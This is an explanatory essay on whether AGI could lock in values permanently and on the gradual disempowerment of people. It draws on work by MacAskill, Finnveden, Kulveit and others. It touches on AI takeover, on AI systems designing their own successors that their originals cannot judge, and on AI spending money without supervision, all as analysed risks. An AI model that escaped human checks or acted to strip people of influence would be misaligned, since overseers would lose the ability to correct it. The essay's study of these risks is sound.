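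### Exact copies and enforceable agreements

The founders of past institutions died, and their successors interpreted the founders' wishes for themselves. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might change this. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

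The philosopher William MacAskill describes how values could persist in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. As the working systems learned and changed, the government could reload the original and ask whether its successors were still faithful to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means. People might also preserve their values by living indefinitely, fixing their own preferences or designing descendants who shared them.

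Saving the original AI exactly is easy, since computers already copy files without error. It is harder to assume that the original could judge successors far more capable than itself. An owner could reject any design that its original AI didn't understand, but the owner would then fall behind a rival that accepted such designs. A dominant government avoids this problem because it has no rival. Several competing owners could avoid it only if they all agreed to reject designs that their original AIs didn't understand.

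MacAskill thinks AGI could enforce such agreements too. Each side would have to verify that all of the other's military and police systems obeyed the treaty, which would require researchers to understand the inner workings of AI models much better than they do today. The owners could then agree to forbid unchecked designs, so that none gained a lead by being careless. If star systems proved easy to defend, the owners could also keep their differences without a treaty. MacAskill acknowledges that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary, but thinks this one might last.

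Exact copying alone would preserve an owner's values but not its influence. The welfare owner in the 200-year example lost nearly all of its share even though it always wanted hospitals. In Harris's model, faithful copying can even help selection. When AI systems design their own successors, fitness need not rise, because a successful system may design worse ones. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies, the population eventually reaches the highest fitness available to it. Selection acts on differences in growth, and copying preserves them. Permanent divergence therefore also requires something that stops those differences from accumulating, such as a treaty or secure borders.

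An owner might not need permanent control at the outset. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Its success depends on how fast the risk of failure falls with each step. If each step had a 90 percent chance of success, the government would have a 48 percent chance of lasting 1,270 years, or seven steps, and would be certain to fail eventually. If the risk of failure began at 10 percent and halved at every step, the government would have an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

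Many groups have tried to lock in their values, but fewer have succeeded. MacAskill mentions the medieval church's destruction of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and the persecutions under Mary I and Elizabeth I of England. Mary's attempt failed when Elizabeth succeeded her and reversed her religious settlement within a year. MacAskill argues that past upheaval is a poor guide to a world with new means of control. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. He expects events in this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

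That estimate is a personal judgment. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his own argument that this may be the most important century in history, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and his co-authors later made the lock-in argument in much more detail, but nobody can yet test an institution of the kind they describe.

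### Institutions that stop needing people

Some apparent values of companies and states may be strategies. A state that funds schools because educated workers pay more tax doesn't value education for its own sake. Suppose it spends 10 billion dollars a year on schools and gets back 15 billion in taxes. If AI takes over most of the work and the schools bring in only 2 billion, they become a net cost of 8 billion. A rival state that closes its schools will then grow faster.

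*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of what institutions do for people depends on the institutions needing them. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who are willing to cooperate. Governments funded mainly by oil need their citizens' taxes less and can be less responsive as a result. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could have the same effect everywhere, and that people would gradually lose influence even if no AI seized power and every system did exactly what its user asked.

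Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a government taxed AI profits and shared them among its citizens, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also warn that people might voluntarily hand over one task after another and lose things they value along the way.

Carlsmith distinguishes between people's labour and the values that direct it. A parent who hires a guard for a child relies on the guard's labour, but the parent's values still determine what the guard protects. In the same way, people could stop working and have AI pursue what they care about. This is a good answer for people who own AI systems or have a secure legal claim on their output, but it doesn't help people whose only influence came from their work.

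Two papers differ in emphasis on how permanent the loss of human influence would be. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a world in which people keep their votes and formal authority but lose real power, and eventually lack the expertise to challenge the machines' decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a stricter test, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Delegating decisions doesn't meet that test by itself, because people often keep the power to change the rules.

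The change may also begin with people competing against each other. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against AI acting alone. Some people would benefit from this early stage and might oppose attempts to stop it.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People respond to what they expect to happen, as when depositors withdraw their money because they fear a bank will fail. If people expect to lose power to AI, their reaction could likewise lead to protests, new laws or serious conflict long before the loss is complete. This is a strong objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable. But strikes work only when employers need the strikers, so resistance has a better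 chance while companies and states still rely on human work.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

If AI companies spent a growing share of their budgets on checking new models, and companies that checked less kept gaining on their rivals, competition would probably continue to shape values. The case for lock-in would be stronger if checking became cheaper while comparisons with frozen early models and independent tests showed no drift over hundreds of generations. It would be stronger still if rival states inspected each other's AI and kept to an agreement even when breaking it would have benefited them.

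To test whether saving had become an end in itself, one could look at owners that had promised to start spending at a certain date or level of wealth. A single postponement would prove little, because the owner might still face a dangerous rival. An owner that kept postponing after the danger had passed would probably have come to value growth for its own sake.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For states, the most useful comparison would be between governments that come to rely on taxes from AI and similar ones that still depend on workers. If schools, pensions and free elections declined mainly in the first group, people had these things partly because their governments needed workers. If they lasted equally well in both groups for several decades,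 either citizens kept real influence or their governments valued these things all along.
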